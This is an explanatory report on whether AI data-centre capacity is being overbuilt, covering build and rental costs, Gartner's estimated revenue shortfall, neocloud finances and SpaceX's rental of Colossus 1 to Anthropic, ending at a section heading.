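# AI data-centre oversupply: what happens to computing capacity if the AI market consolidates

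## How AI computing capacity is built, rented and paid for

AI data centres are in oversupply when companies offer more computing capacity for artificial intelligence than buyers will take at a price that covers its full cost. An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips that provide compute, the computing capacity companies use to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which Nvidia first sold for video games and which suit the arithmetic of neural networks. People in the industry also use "GPU" loosely for rival AI chips such as Google's TPUs. Buyers usually rent compute by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour.

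Companies now spend close to a trillion dollars a year on AI data centres and chips. Much of that spending depends on the plans of a few frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them may not survive as independent competitors. If the market consolidates, the owners of capacity meant for the departed firms will have to re-let it, sell it cheaply or leave it idle. Which of these happens, and who takes the loss, depends on what the capacity consists of and who has promised to pay for it.

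### The layers of a data centre

The largest AI sites cover hundreds or thousands of acres and draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, in some cases a gigawatt, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Fortune (2026) describes GPU racks so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors of older data centres, and outdoor cooling towers that chill the water used to carry off the heat. Power limits how many chips a site can hold, so the industry measures data centres in megawatts and gigawatts.

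A gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs around $40 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power infrastructure. The research group Epoch AI estimates $38 billion in *The finances of AI*. The broker Bernstein put the figure at $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia had told investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein attributed the gap to Nvidia looking ahead to later, more expensive generations of chips.

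Purchase prices alone are misleading because the parts of a data centre wear out at different speeds. A company that buys a server has to recover the price, plus a return on the money invested, before the server is worthless. The yearly sum needed is the price multiplied by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the annual return investors require and n is the number of years the asset lasts. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, so a dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year and a dollar spent on the building costs 13 cents. The yearly figures below come from 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), a Chinese financial news page that lists the results of Epoch's model item by item. Dividing each figure by its factor gives the rough purchase price.

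| Layer of a 1 GW data centre | Purchase price | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (GPUs, memory, processors) | about $21bn | $5.0bn | 59% |
| Networking | about $5bn | $1.2bn | 14% |
| Building, cooling, electrical plant | about $11bn | $1.4bn | 16% |
| Substations and other utility works | under $0.2bn | $0.02bn | under 1% |
| Land | a small fraction of 1% to 1% of the total | $0.013bn | under 1% |
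| Operation (electricity, tax, maintenance, staff, water) | none | $0.9bn | 11% |

The building cost agrees with the property firm JLL's forecast of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, reported by Quartz (2026). Bernstein gives a more detailed breakdown of the purchase price, in which GPUs account for 39 per cent and networking for 13 per cent. Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third, including generators and turbines at 6 per cent, transformers at 5 per cent and cooling at 4 per cent.

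Land and the substation cost almost nothing compared with the chips, but the right to draw power is often the hardest part to obtain. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important as advances in models and chips. Politics adds to the difficulty, as Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centres, according to *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026). A site that already has a power connection may therefore be worth much more than the table suggests.

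Company accounts are the usual guide to how long equipment lasts. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of the big cloud companies' capital spending, quotes Alphabet, Google's parent, as telling investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40. The short end of that range presumably covers cooling and electrical plant, and the long end covers the concrete structure. The computing equipment is therefore both the most expensive part of a site and the shortest-lived. The six-year figure is a forecast, since the GB200, the Nvidia generation in Epoch's model, has been on the market for only about two years. If the computing equipment lasts three years, Epoch's yearly cost for the whole site rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion; if it lasts seven, the cost falls to $7 billion.

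### Who pays whom

A chip maker, usually Nvidia, sells the GPUs and collects its money near the start. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's gross profit is about 29 per cent of all spending on an AI data centre. A developer finds the land, secures the power and constructs the building, then leases it to a company that fills it with chips. The tenant may be a hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud and internet companies that own many data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta), or a neocloud, a smaller company whose main business is renting out GPUs, such as CoreWeave or Nebius. Hyperscalers and neoclouds rent compute to the frontier labs, which sell subscriptions and metered access to the public and to other businesses.

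In practice, the chains are more complicated. CoreWeave's leading customers are Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, according to MacCarthy, so a hyperscaler with its own data centres also rents from a neocloud, and a lab that rents from Microsoft may be using a machine that Microsoft rents from another company. Google's parent, Alphabet, uses its own TPUs alongside Nvidia's GPUs, in data centres that it mostly builds itself and sometimes leases. It also sells complete TPU systems to customers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, these sales contributed meaningfully to Alphabet's growth in the third quarter.

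Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a lab that rents its compute fails, the company that owns the machines is left with them. If Meta gave up on frontier models, it would still have its GPUs and a use for many of them, since the software that picks posts and advertisements for its users runs on the same kind of chip.

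Users' payments do not yet cover the full cost of AI computing capacity, so investors and lenders supply the rest. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier, then spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. It has told prospective shareholders that it expects to spend at least $518 billion with six infrastructure partners over the coming decade. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a growing separation between the companies that use compute and those that own it. Developers, infrastructure funds and private equity provide the equity, while banks, private credit funds and bond buyers lend the rest. Quartz reported that one campus in Michigan needed $16 billion in financing, for which Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds. Who loses money when a tenant stops paying depends on the terms of such leases and loans.

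Even the hyperscalers have begun to spend more than they take in. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo, and the company raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares. Fitzgerald calculates that the big four's free cash flow over the preceding twelve months fell 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion.

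Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year before. These totals cover each whole company, including Amazon's retail business. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent that quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the four companies and the software company Oracle will together spend more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. Epoch AI expects spending by the AI industry worldwide to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost one per cent of world output. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone are likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

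### Training and inference

Labs use compute in two main ways. The first is training, which produces a model. Thousands of GPUs process enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers and continually exchanging results. They therefore have to sit close together on a very fast network, which is one reason networking accounts for such a large share of the cost. Research uses compute in much the same way, for many smaller experiments.

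Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. A single server or rack can often handle a request, so inference can run at scattered sites and on older chips, as long as enough machines are free when users are awake. The computing needed for inference grows with usage. MacCarthy notes that Google was processing 9.7 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month in May 2024 and over 3.2 quadrillion a month in May 2026.

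A lab's closure also affects inference and training differently. Most of the lab's customers will take their requests to another company's model, so most of the inference demand remains. The lab's training stops, and no competitor needs to carry out the lab's next training run, although a competitor with money may want the machines for a larger run of its own.

### Full cost, running cost and the course of a glut

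The full cost of compute is the price per GPU-hour needed to cover the chip, the building, financing and operation. The running cost is the cost of operating an installed GPU, mainly electricity, cooling, staff and repairs.

Epoch's figures imply a full cost of about $2 per GPU-hour and a running cost of about 20 cents. About $21 billion of servers, at a little over $3 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, comes to nearly half a million GPUs. Dividing the yearly bill of $8.5 billion by the hours those GPUs can run in a year gives the full cost, and dividing the $0.9 billion of operating expense by the same hours gives the running cost. Both figures assume that the owner sells every hour; an owner who sells only 70 per cent of them needs almost $2.90 for each one to break even. The running cost stays well below the full cost even if power is more expensive. Epoch assumes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour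 and machines that draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average. Bernstein's assumption of 15 cents and full use more than doubles the electricity bill, to $1.3 billion, but the running cost is still under 40 cents per GPU-hour.

If too many GPUs are on offer and the rent drops to $1 an hour, the owner of an installed machine loses a dollar an hour against full cost. Switching the machine off would save 20 cents but lose the dollar of rent, so the owner keeps renting it out. Other owners reason the same way, and they can undercut one another a long way before switching off saves anyone money. A glut therefore lowers prices first and idles machines only later. In between, owners record the loss as impairments, which are write-downs of assets that are no longer expected to earn back their recorded value.

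When rents fall, companies stop buying new machines well before they switch off installed ones. A company that has yet to order its chips still has most of the full cost ahead of it, so at a rent of $1 it will drop the purchase, while a company with installed machines will keep running them at full capacity. Among installed machines, the older ones are switched off first. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found that a GB200 system costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per GPU to buy and equip as one built on the older H100 chip, but its operating cost per GPU is not much higher. Because the newer chip does far more work in an hour, each unit of work costs more to run on the old one.

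Contracts obscure this sequence. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused, so a struggling lab may leave GPUs idle for months while the provider reports them as fully rented. If the lab resells the spare hours instead, short-term rents fall, but the provider's income holds up until the contract ends.

None of these signs was visible in 2026. Quartz reported a data-centre vacancy rate of 1.4 per cent, a record low, and Epoch found that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. MacCarthy, who expects a glut, accepts that there is a shortage now.

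### Leaders, laggards and three kinds of consolidation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field at the end of 2026. Anthropic has grown fastest, with annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Its compute spending has been rising fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. Meta is spending heavily to catch up, and says that its new agent, Muse, is very compute-intensive and will become profitable only after large efficiency gains. xAI, Elon Musk's lab and now part of SpaceX, has fallen so far behind that it rents its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, though it is still enlarging Colossus 2. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

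The xAI lease is an early case of the mildest form of consolidation, in which weaker labs drop out or shrink. This frees a modest amount of capacity that is already running, so stronger labs that are short of compute can take it over almost unchanged. Colossus 1 supplies around 300,000 H100-equivalents (the compute of that many Nvidia H100 chips). On Epoch's estimates, xAI as a whole had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 at the end of 2025, around 4 per cent of the roughly 16 million then operating worldwide.

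The failure of a leading lab would release far more capacity, most of it held by other companies. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Leading labs have also signed for capacity that does not exist yet, so a failure would leave cloud companies, neoclouds and developers with half-built sites and chip orders as well as working GPUs. Some of the working capacity would suit few other customers. Much of Anthropic's compute is in an Amazon campus in Indiana that held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2, Amazon's own chip, and a new customer would have to adapt its software to that chip.

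Computing capacity could also lose its users without any fall in the number of people using AI, if leading AI companies merge or move their work to their own chips. Two merged labs would need only one programme of training runs, which would leave a surplus of large, tightly networked clusters, but they would still run inference for both sets of customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all developing their own chips, and Bernstein estimates that racks built on such chips cut the capital cost of a data centre by about 19 per cent. A lab or hyperscaler that switches to in-house chips still buys compute but stops renting Nvidia GPUs from neoclouds, which then have chips to re-let and loans to repay, even if total demand for compute is still rising.

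## The view that more is being built than buyers can pay for

Companies can build too much AI capacity even if each one forecasts total demand correctly. This happens when the market shares they plan for add up to more than 100%.

Suppose customers in some future year will need 100 units of compute, and four labs compete to supply them. Each lab believes it can win 40 per cent of the market, so each arranges for 40 units. A lab with a strong model and a growing customer base could easily defend that plan to its investors, but the four labs together would have 160 units. If they split the market evenly, each sells 25 units and uses 62.5 per cent of its capacity. At a full cost of $2 per GPU-hour of capacity, each lab would need to charge $3.20 per hour sold to break even, but its 15 idle units would give it a strong reason to cut its price.

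The surplus remains if one lab fails. The other three still hold 120 units, and the failed lab's 40 units belong to a cloud company or neocloud that now wants a new tenant. Growth in demand would remove the surplus, provided the labs stop adding capacity. If demand doubles every year, it reaches 160 units in about eight months. At 30 per cent a year, reaching that level takes nearly two years, roughly a third of the six years that Alphabet expects a server to last.

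A lab that expects an oversupply still has reason to build. It loses money if it builds too much, but if it builds too little while its rivals press ahead, it may lose its customers and the means to train a competitive model. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, describe the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. The same thing happens among firms at different levels of the industry, with cloud companies designing chips and models and labs planning data centres. "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be," Will Sommer, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, told Bloomberg (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down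 risk*). A full-stack company owns everything from the chips to the product that customers use.

Announced plans somewhat exaggerate the oversupply. MacCarthy notes that some developers file the same request for power with several utilities, which creates "phantom" data centres that nobody intends to build. Utilities have begun to remove these requests from their waiting lists.

### Gartner's estimate

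Sommer and two colleagues at Gartner (2026) tried to estimate the excess in dollars. Their estimate, published in October 2026, starts with a forecast that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that the total is $7.5 trillion with 2025 included and that yearly spending approaches $2 trillion by 2030.

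Data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 per cent return on invested capital. Gartner treats 12 per cent as the hurdle rate, the lowest return investors will accept. It expects businesses and consumers to provide no more than $3.6 trillion of revenue attributable to the data centres, which leaves a shortfall of $4.9 trillion.

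Gartner estimates that if companies keep spending at the current pace, more than $3.5 trillion could be at risk of being written down by the end of 2030, and more than $4 trillion through 2032. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, reports that Gartner does not expect owners to reach the 12 per cent return before the end of 2032. The sum at risk is smaller than the shortfall, presumably because part of the shortfall is profit that owners hoped for, and they can write down only what they have recorded as an asset.

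Hong reports two further figures that are missing from Gartner's announcement. Revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030", and no more than 30 per cent of it will count towards the capital investment. That is at most about $1.3 trillion, so these figures contradict the $3.6 trillion if all of them are totals for the whole period.

The figures fit together if $4.4 trillion is the revenue of the single year 2030. In its May 2026 forecast, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI other than infrastructure at $0.79 trillion in 2025, $1.16 trillion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2027. If $4.4 trillion were a running total up to 2030, those three years would make up four-fifths of it. If spending keeps growing by about 40 per cent a year, roughly its forecast pace for 2027, it reaches $4.4 trillion in 2030 and totals about $12.5 trillion from 2026 to 2030.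 Thirty per cent of that total is $3.8 trillion, close to Gartner's "no more than" $3.6 trillion. Gartner uses "by 2030" in the same way elsewhere. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) reports Gartner's forecast of a $1.2 trillion opportunity in AI services by 2030, which must also be a yearly figure, since Gartner already expects $0.76 trillion of spending on AI services in 2027.

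The 30 per cent share is low because most of what customers spend on AI pays for other things. A bank that hires consultants to introduce AI pays mainly for their time, and a software company that adds an AI feature still has salaries and marketing to cover. Gartner also expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own significant infrastructure, because most AI firms rent their compute. The consultancy Bain reached a similar result using a different method, estimating that spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and that AI services would have to earn over $6 trillion a year to pay for it, according to *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026).

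### How the shortfall changes with the assumptions

On Gartner's figures, the shortfall would remain even after a large change in any one assumption. To close it, owners would need 2.4 times the expected revenue, or about two-thirds of all AI revenue instead of 30 per cent. The required return matters much less, because capital spending accounts for $7.5 trillion of the $8.5 trillion owners need. Even if investors wanted no return, they would be $3.9 trillion short.

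That small difference between spending and required revenue suggests that Gartner's estimate requires owners to recover almost the full price of their equipment by the end of 2030, though its announcement gives no formula. If so, the estimate is strict for equipment bought late in the period, because a server installed in 2030 will earn most of its revenue after that year.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose a yearly test that avoids this difficulty. In any year t, an owner's AI revenue should satisfy

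revenue(t) ≥ CapEx(t) / L + Opex(t) + r × K(t)

where CapEx is capital spending, L is the useful life of the equipment in years, Opex is the running cost, K is the capital invested and r is the return that investors require. Each year bears only its own share of the purchase price.

To apply this test roughly to the whole industry, suppose companies spend $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026, and then $1.2, $1.4, $1.6 and $1.8 trillion, which adds up to Gartner's $7.5 trillion. Two-thirds goes on computing equipment that lasts six years and one-third on buildings and power equipment that last 20. Running costs are 2.4 cents a year per dollar invested, as in Epoch AI's figures. Spreading the cost over the life of the assets with the capital recovery factor reduces the revenue needed through 2030 to $4.2 trillion at a 12 per cent return. The table compares the two methods in trillions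 of dollars.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed through 2030 | Revenue expected | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's own figures | 8.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Gartner, with no return or financing cost | 7.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Gartner, with AI revenue 50% higher | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Gartner, with half of AI revenue reaching data-centre owners | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Cost spread over asset lives, 12% return | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
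| Cost spread, 8% return | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Cost spread, 12% return, chips last three years | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Cost spread, 12% return, AI revenue 50% higher | 4.2 | 5.4 | none (1.2 surplus) |

Spreading the cost out still leaves owners short in 2030. The $7.5 trillion of assets would cost about $1.7 trillion that year, while owners would earn $1.3 trillion, or 30 per cent of the year's $4.4 trillion of AI revenue. That is about three-quarters of their full cost. Revenue would have to rise by another 30 per cent to pay for what companies had already built, and by more if they kept building. This is a poor investment, though much less alarming than a $4.9 trillion shortfall implies, and the estimate depends heavily on how long the chips last.

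Gartner's more recent forecasts point to a larger shortfall. In November 2026 Gartner raised its forecast of infrastructure spending in 2027 to $2.4 trillion, from $1.9 trillion in May, while its forecast for all other AI spending stayed at about $1.6 trillion. The infrastructure category includes devices and rented compute, so it is larger than what data-centre owners invest. Gartner attributes part of the increase to the rising price of memory chips. More expensive memory makes a data centre harder to pay off but adds no compute, so the financial excess can grow faster than the excess of computing capacity.

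### The neoclouds

Gartner expects more than 80 per cent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Amazon or Google can carry unprofitable data centres for years on income from their other businesses, but a neocloud has to earn a return on its GPUs soon. Gartner forecasts that spending on rented AI infrastructure will grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, about 38 per cent a year. Sommer considers this too slow for most providers to recover their investment before a new generation of chips replaces theirs.

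The neoclouds' losses give this view some support. Gradient Flow's *The Bear Case for AI Data Centers* reports that CoreWeave lost $1.17 billion in 2025 and a further $740 million in the first quarter of 2026, when Nebius had an adjusted loss of $100 million. It argues that renting out GPUs is a commodity business with high capital costs, so AI usage can grow quickly while the companies that supply the infrastructure earn little. However, losses during rapid expansion are weaker evidence than they look, because a neocloud incurs interest and depreciation on new sites before they are full.

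Gartner's market figures may also leave out much of what neoclouds sell. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that end users would spend $37.5 billion on rented AI infrastructure in 2026. By the third quarter of that year, Anthropic alone was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Either the forecast was far too low or Gartner's category excludes most of what frontier labs pay to cloud companies. If it excludes those payments, the $174 billion understates the market for a company such as CoreWeave, which rents to OpenAI. Gartner's figures would better fit a small neocloud that rents a few thousand GPUs to ordinary businesses.

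A neocloud that is sold to a larger company also ceases to operate independently, so 80 per cent of neoclouds could disappear as separate firms while most of their data centres stayed in use.

### A temporary shortage and a market like the airlines'

Oversupply could still follow the present shortage of capacity, because sites that companies order during a shortage open a year or more later. MacCarthy's argument depends on this delay. He accepts Morgan Stanley's forecast that demand will outrun new capacity through 2028, but still expects companies to build more than customers will eventually pay for, as they did with railways and internet cables. Prices and construction would then collapse until supply and demand matched again. MacCarthy thinks this collapse could cause a recession, because AI spending has grown so large, and that the United States has no policy tools to prevent it. Investors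 there are generally free to put their money where they expect the best return, even if their combined choices lead to a crash.

MacCarthy bases this argument on how investment booms usually go, and he gives no date for the downturn. Most of the evidence that demand will weaken comes from his later article with Klaus. They argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. Companies are moving routine work to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and using software that sends each task to the cheapest adequate model. Spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had levelled off at about 11 per cent of the revenue from the company's tools. Goldman Sachs has barred staff other than engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the expense.

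These observations are stronger evidence that customers are watching their bills than that they are using less AI. A company that switches to a cheaper model still needs GPUs to run it, though fewer per task, and may give the model more tasks. Spending on Fable 5 plateaued only as a share of total spending, which was growing fast.

MacCarthy and Klaus add that public opposition may shrink the glut. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. If the industry can support 100 new data centres and companies plan 1,000, they write, local resistance could prevent some of the 900 unnecessary ones. In their view, politicians would be protecting AI companies from overbuilding, which no company can avoid alone. But local politics determines which sites are blocked, so opposition may also stop useful data centres.

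Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI boom, expects the leading AI companies to struggle even if demand holds up. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, summarises his case from an article in the Financial Times. Marcus argues that these companies build nearly the same product, so none has a lasting advantage and they compete on price. Training and running new models keeps their expenses high, which leaves margins low or negative. He compares them to airlines, which also have small margins, fierce competition, high expenses and a dependence on outside suppliers for hardware. Investors who expect the near-monopolies of earlier technology giants would then be paying for profits that never arrive. He also doubts that the assets will keep their value, because new chips make old ones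 worth less and more efficient models may need fewer expensive chips.

Airlines have lost money for long periods while carrying more passengers, so Marcus's comparison explains how investors could do badly in a growing industry. It fits AI models less well. If they were interchangeable, customers would choose suppliers by price, but Anthropic's revenue has grown many times over in a year while xAI has spare capacity. The comparison may suit the neoclouds better, as they rent out the same Nvidia chips and compete on little besides price and reliability.

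Wang and Chen look at asset prices and define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that its expected future income cannot justify. This differs from oversupply, because a chip maker's shares can be overpriced while every chip is in use, and data centres can be half empty after investors have already marked them down to a sensible price.

Wang and Chen's May 2026 paper reviews methods for detecting bubbles and proposes combining five kinds of evidence. One of these, the explosive-root test, checks whether a price grows faster the higher it already is. Wang and Chen point out that this test cannot establish a bubble on its own, because a young company's income may also be growing explosively. They sketch how the tests could be applied to AI, but base their own conclusion on existing evidence about revenue, investment and adoption. They find "a real technological revolution with localized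 bubble dynamics". In their view, the leading chip makers have large profits and identifiable customers, while the weaker areas are the highly valued private labs, application companies with little of their own to offer, and speculative data-centre projects.

Wang and Chen's paper partly supports the oversupply view. They consider a data centre most at risk when its owner has borrowed for many years on the assumption that its GPUs will stay busy throughout, because new generations of chips arrive before the loan is repaid. They also warn that customers may order twice as many chips as they need during a shortage, so that some of today's demand disappears once supply recovers. This would make the shortage a poor guide to how much capacity buyers want.

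### Revenue has grown faster than forecast

Most forecasters have so far expected too little from AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. If total AI revenue beats Gartner's forecast by a similar margin, the extra revenue would close over half of the $0.6 trillion gap that remains when owners spread their costs over the life of the assets, but very little of the $4.9 trillion gap.

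Todd's comparison also gives some support to the other side, because the leaders of AI companies, unlike nearly everybody else, were slightly too optimistic. Companies decide how much to build based on their leaders' expectations. The four-lab example depends on roughly this kind of mild overconfidence, with each leader planning for a large share of the market.

Gartner's forecast may be low for another reason. Gartner expects spending on generative AI models to be only $51 billion in 2027, about half of what Todd counts for two labs in 2026. It probably records many subscriptions and coding tools as software, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. But the split between labs and other sellers matters, because labs spend a far larger share of their revenue on compute than consultancies or ordinary software companies do. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was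 larger than its average quarterly revenue in the first half of the year. If labs take a growing share of AI revenue, more than 30 per cent of the total could reach data-centre owners. At present, investors rather than customers fund some of the labs' payments, which will last only as long as investors are willing to fund them.

Gartner does not predict that AI will fail to sell. John-David Lovelock, who wrote the October research with Sommer and another colleague, said earlier in 2026 that "there's not a problem with the revenue that's going to flow into AI", CIO Dive reported. He expected a consolidation that year that some companies would not survive, and called it a normal part of a new technology's development. The two positions are compatible if customers spend heavily on AI and most of the money goes to companies that do not own data centres.

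### A write-down need not switch anything off

Data-centre owners can take very large write-downs while their machines stay in use. In the 2030 calculation, their revenue covers about three-quarters of their full cost. That is far more than their running cost, so they would keep the GPUs on.

A poor return does not always lead to a write-down either. Under American accounting rules, a company writes down equipment it still uses only if the total cash it expects from that equipment, not discounted for time, is less than its book value. A data centre that earns 3 per cent a year disappoints investors who wanted 12 per cent, but it passes this test. Gartner's $3.5 trillion is therefore better read as the value of assets at risk than as a forecast of losses.

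When a write-down comes or a failing owner sells, the lower value can make the machines profitable for somebody else. Epoch's full cost of $2 per GPU-hour consists of about $1.80 for the chips and the building and 20 cents for running them. A buyer who acquires the site for two-thirds of its original cost, with the chips still nearly new, needs $1.20 per GPU-hour for the purchase and 20 cents for operation. That buyer breaks even at a rent of $1.40, at which the first owner was losing 60 cents an hour.

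Unfinished sites are in a worse position, since someone still has to pay for the remaining work and the chips. Suppliers would suffer too. Gradient Flow reckons that if a single hyperscaler cut its GPU orders by 20 to 30 per cent, this would hurt chip makers, power developers, construction firms and indebted neoclouds in turn, even if people used as much AI as before.

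## The view that surviving firms will take over the capacity of those that fail

A data centre that loses its tenant keeps much of its value if another company wants the machines, and people who expect a smooth consolidation think one will. They argue that when a lab closes, its users move to a rival, which then needs more compute to serve them, and that renting a site that already has chips and power is the quickest way to get it.

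Elon Musk made a similar argument to SpaceX staff. He said companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power, according to a New York Times report from November cited in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). By then SpaceX was renting out a large part of its own computing power.

### The Colossus 1 rental

SpaceX acquired xAI's Memphis data centres when it absorbed the company early in 2026. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of the oldest one, Colossus 1. The site gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion and supplies 276,000 H100-equivalents.

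Anthropic was short of compute at the time. It had capped customers' use and begun to charge by usage, and it announced looser limits for most paying subscribers with the deal. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was running work at Colossus 1 by 1 June, less than four weeks after the announcement, whereas a new site of that size takes years to build.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's stock-market listing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payment also covers some capacity at the newer Colossus 2. Bloomberg (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion.

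One year's rent, $15 billion, is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost of Colossus 1. If the rent covered only the 220,000 GPUs there, Anthropic would be paying about $7.80 per GPU-hour, nearly four times the full cost of about $2 that Epoch's figures imply for a newer site. The rent also covers capacity at Colossus 2, which lowers the true price by an unknown amount, but even with twice as many GPUs Anthropic would be paying $3.90 per GPU-hour. Epoch also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. In this case the owner of unwanted capacity made a profit on it.

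SpaceX gave up Colossus 1 because it was poorly suited to xAI's own models. Bloomberg reported the reasons in June, and *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, a Chinese-language article by 卜, recounts its report in full. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses linked into one cluster. Colossus 1 is more than ten miles from the other two, and the distance and an ageing network delayed traffic between them. The site also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a training run the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. SpaceX decided to keep the newer campuses, which have more uniform chips, for itself and to rent out Colossus 1 instead of spending more on repairs.

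Anthropic uses the site mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A slow link to another campus has little effect on inference, and each generation of chip can handle its own share of the requests. The site's weaknesses for training therefore matter much less to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

Accounts differ on whether SpaceX had spare capacity when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX told investors that the deal was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, writes that SpaceX had no surplus and rented the site out because it could not make it work. Both accounts can be true, because machines that their owner cannot use well are spare in practice.

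### A larger business, on three months' notice

The deal has since grown, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity Anthropic ordered, which the New York Times expected in December 2026. Faisal reports that Google also pays SpaceX roughly $800 million a month, while 卜, citing Reuters, gives $920 million from October. Anthropic and Google now provide over half of SpaceX's revenue. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls this arrangement paradoxical because SpaceX earns the money from companies it wants to beat. Reflection AI, a smaller lab, also rents compute from SpaceX.

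At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Within a year, a weaker lab's capacity has become a major part of a stronger lab's supply, as expected under this view.

SpaceX cannot count on this income for long. Either side can end the original agreements at 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to only about $3.75 billion of the $45 billion at any time. Musk said SpaceX had asked for a short-term arrangement because it might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Under this clause, SpaceX can take the machines back or ask for a higher rent during a shortage, but in a glut Anthropic could leave or demand a discount. Anthropic has already handed back H200 chips, and SpaceX has cut its prices.

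The xAI case is also easier than a failure would be, because xAI had a rich parent that could wait for a good offer, and xAI was still training its own models next door. When a lab that rents its machines goes bankrupt, the cloud company has to find a new tenant while its lenders expect payment. A shortage would help the cloud company as it helped SpaceX, but the new tenant would know that the cloud company was in a hurry.

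### Meta's fallback

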